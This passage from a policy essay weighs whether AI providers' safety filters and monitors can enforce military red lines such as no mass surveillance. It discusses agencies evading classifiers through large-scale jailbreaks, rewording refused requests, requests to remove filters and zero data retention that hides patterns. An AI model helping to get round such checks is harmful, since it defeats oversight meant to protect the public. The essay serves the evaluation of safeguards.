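Sarah Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, raised a different problem, which is that companies can change their red lines. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and gave feedback on its military policies before she left in June 2025. OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021, then replaced the ban in 2024 with wording that was "light on specifics". She argued that vague, changeable policies preserve "optionality" for a company's leaders. Anthropic's limits may change too,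 since Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that the technology was not yet reliable enough. A filter can enforce only the current policy, so even a very good one may stop blocking a use after the provider revises its rules.

Shoker's main example was a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open-source models. A spokesperson told Bloomberg on 12 February that such use would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. Shoker thought the policy could be read as allowing or forbidding this use, depending on whether a tool that turns spoken commands into digital ones counts as part of a weapon. She suggested that such assurances may serve to dampen criticism from employees and the public, but also that companies may misunderstand how people and machines share decisions in war. She relied only on public reporting, so her account is an informed reading of the companies'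 statements and offers no inside evidence about the 2026 deal.

### OpenAI's defence

Two weeks after that assurance, OpenAI criticised other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. It argued, in effect, that software OpenAI runs can keep working even if a customer breaks its promise to follow a policy. OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready.

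The general argument is sound, but it applies only where OpenAI runs the model. Anyone can run its open-source models without its classifiers, so for the drone trial OpenAI had to rely on the kind of safeguard it criticised. The safeguards for the classified deployment were still unsettled when OpenAI said that prohibited uses "cannot happen". On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said that their terms "are still being negotiated". The two sides had allowed three months to settle questions including the technical safety mechanisms.

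Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, objected in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI presented its safety layer as new when Claude Gov already had refusal training, classifiers and engineers to support it. He believed that Claude Gov's classifiers could block requests, but the California court later found that its monitor could only record a score. OpenAI's arrangement therefore appears to give the provider more control, if it works as described. Mowshowitz thought the deal depended primarily on trust between the two sides and secondarily on the software. He still expected a working safety layer to set "a much higher practical bar" for misuse than the contract would.

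#### The argument from scale

Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing for himself and not the company, gave a more specific defence in *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* (2026). He argued that no safety layer is perfect, but that an imperfect one can still prevent *mass* surveillance, because the government would have to use jailbreaks on a large scale without anyone detecting them.

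This argument is stronger for detection than for blocking. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 surveillance requests and the filter blocks 20 per cent, which is one possible reading of Amodei's estimate. The agency still gets 8,000 answers and can reword the requests that failed, but it has also caused 2,000 refusals. Those would stand out if the filter blocked only 1 per cent of ordinary requests, since 10,000 of them would cause about 100 refusals, but not if it blocked 20 per cent of ordinary requests too. Amodei's low estimate and Barak's confidence could therefore both be right, provided that the filter blocks surveillance requests more often than ordinary ones and someone outside the agency can count the refusals.

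Readers questioned both conditions in replies to Barak. One thought jailbreaks were a smaller problem than surveillance that looks like ordinary data analysis and so needs none. Others said OpenAI might never see the pattern if the Pentagon has zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no record of requests. Barak agreed that surveillance would require different methods from biology and cyber attacks, but thought OpenAI could follow the same general process of testing for weaknesses and adding countermeasures. He was glad that the deal excluded intelligence agencies for now, because their prohibited work might be harder to distinguish from their permitted work.

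The same critic asked how likely OpenAI would be to stop a department acting in bad faith, and considered even 50 per cent "a big stretch". That figure is as much a guess as Amodei's 20 per cent. Barak wrote that the company needed to measure the risk.

### What an imperfect filter still does

Even a filter that would fail against a determined institution can stop careless misuse, such as a programmer forgetting to add an approval step. Careless users may far outnumber those who mean to break the rules.

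Refusals and warnings also leave a record that makes a deliberate breach harder to deny. Removing the filter can leave evidence too, because someone has to ask the provider to do it, and the provider's staff then know about the request. The Pentagon's wish for models with "minimal refusal rates" became public because it appeared in a contract document. Such records restrain officials only if a court, an inspector or a journalist can eventually obtain them.

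A weak filter can do harm by replacing a stronger safeguard. Employees who believe that software has solved the problem may stop asking what the customer is doing, and legislators may see less need for a law. Suppose a filter stops 20 per cent of prohibited uses, but a company is so reassured by it that it drops an outside audit that would have stopped half. The company would then prevent fewer prohibited uses than before, even though the filter worked as its makers expected. This is the more serious version of Amodei's complaint, and it holds whether or not anyone at OpenAI was insincere.

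### Evidence that would separate the two purposes

Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish a filter meant for prevention from one kept mainly for reputation. Most of the existing evidence concerns commercial services.

| Evidence | Commercial services | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published counts of blocked requests | Anthropic has published refusal rates on ordinary traffic | None known; its monitor cannot block, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | None in OpenAI's announcement |
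| Tests by independent outsiders | Yes, by a government institute and private firms | None known; the customer and its cloud host run tests | None in the announcement; outsiders would need clearances |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Partly; both companies define which jailbreaks count as serious | No public criteria for the red lines | Published red lines, but no required detection rate in the announcement |
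| Business lost to keep a filter | No clear case | Anthropic lost Pentagon work over written limits, not a filter | OpenAI says it rejected a request for fewer refusals and kept the contract |

Counts of blocked requests are the easiest figures to publish, but they are also the easiest to misread. A thousand blocks could all be false refusals, and zero blocks could mean that nobody tried anything prohibited or that the filter does not work. Outside testers with security clearance could learn more by planting prohibited tasks among the real ones. If they planted 50 and the filter stopped ten, its true block rate for tasks of that kind would probably be between 11 and 33 per cent. They would also need to plant permitted tasks to count false refusals. Even then, they would measure the filter's performance only on the kinds of task they thought to include.

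The criteria have to be set before the test, because otherwise almost any result can count as success. A provider could commit to catching at least 80 per cent of the planted surveillance tasks while blocking no more than 1 per cent of the permitted ones, and to suspending the service if it failed. The Pentagon said in March that it would convene a working group with AI companies and cloud providers, and that group could agree on such figures. But all the members that OpenAI listed either sell the systems or use them, so someone else would have to check the results.

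Lost business is the best evidence of motive, since a company seldom gives up revenue for a safeguard it considers useless. Anthropic provides the closest example. It gave up its Pentagon work to keep two written limits. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that in 2025 it had also turned down contractors who worked with federal law enforcement and wanted exceptions for uses such as surveillance of US citizens. These decisions show that Anthropic was willing to lose revenue over its policies, but not that its software enforces them. Refusing the Pentagon also brought some benefits, as Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. OpenAI says it rejected "minimal refusal rates", but it isn't publicly known to have lost anything by doing so. Clearer evidence would be a provider keeping a particular filter after a customer threatened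 to leave over it.
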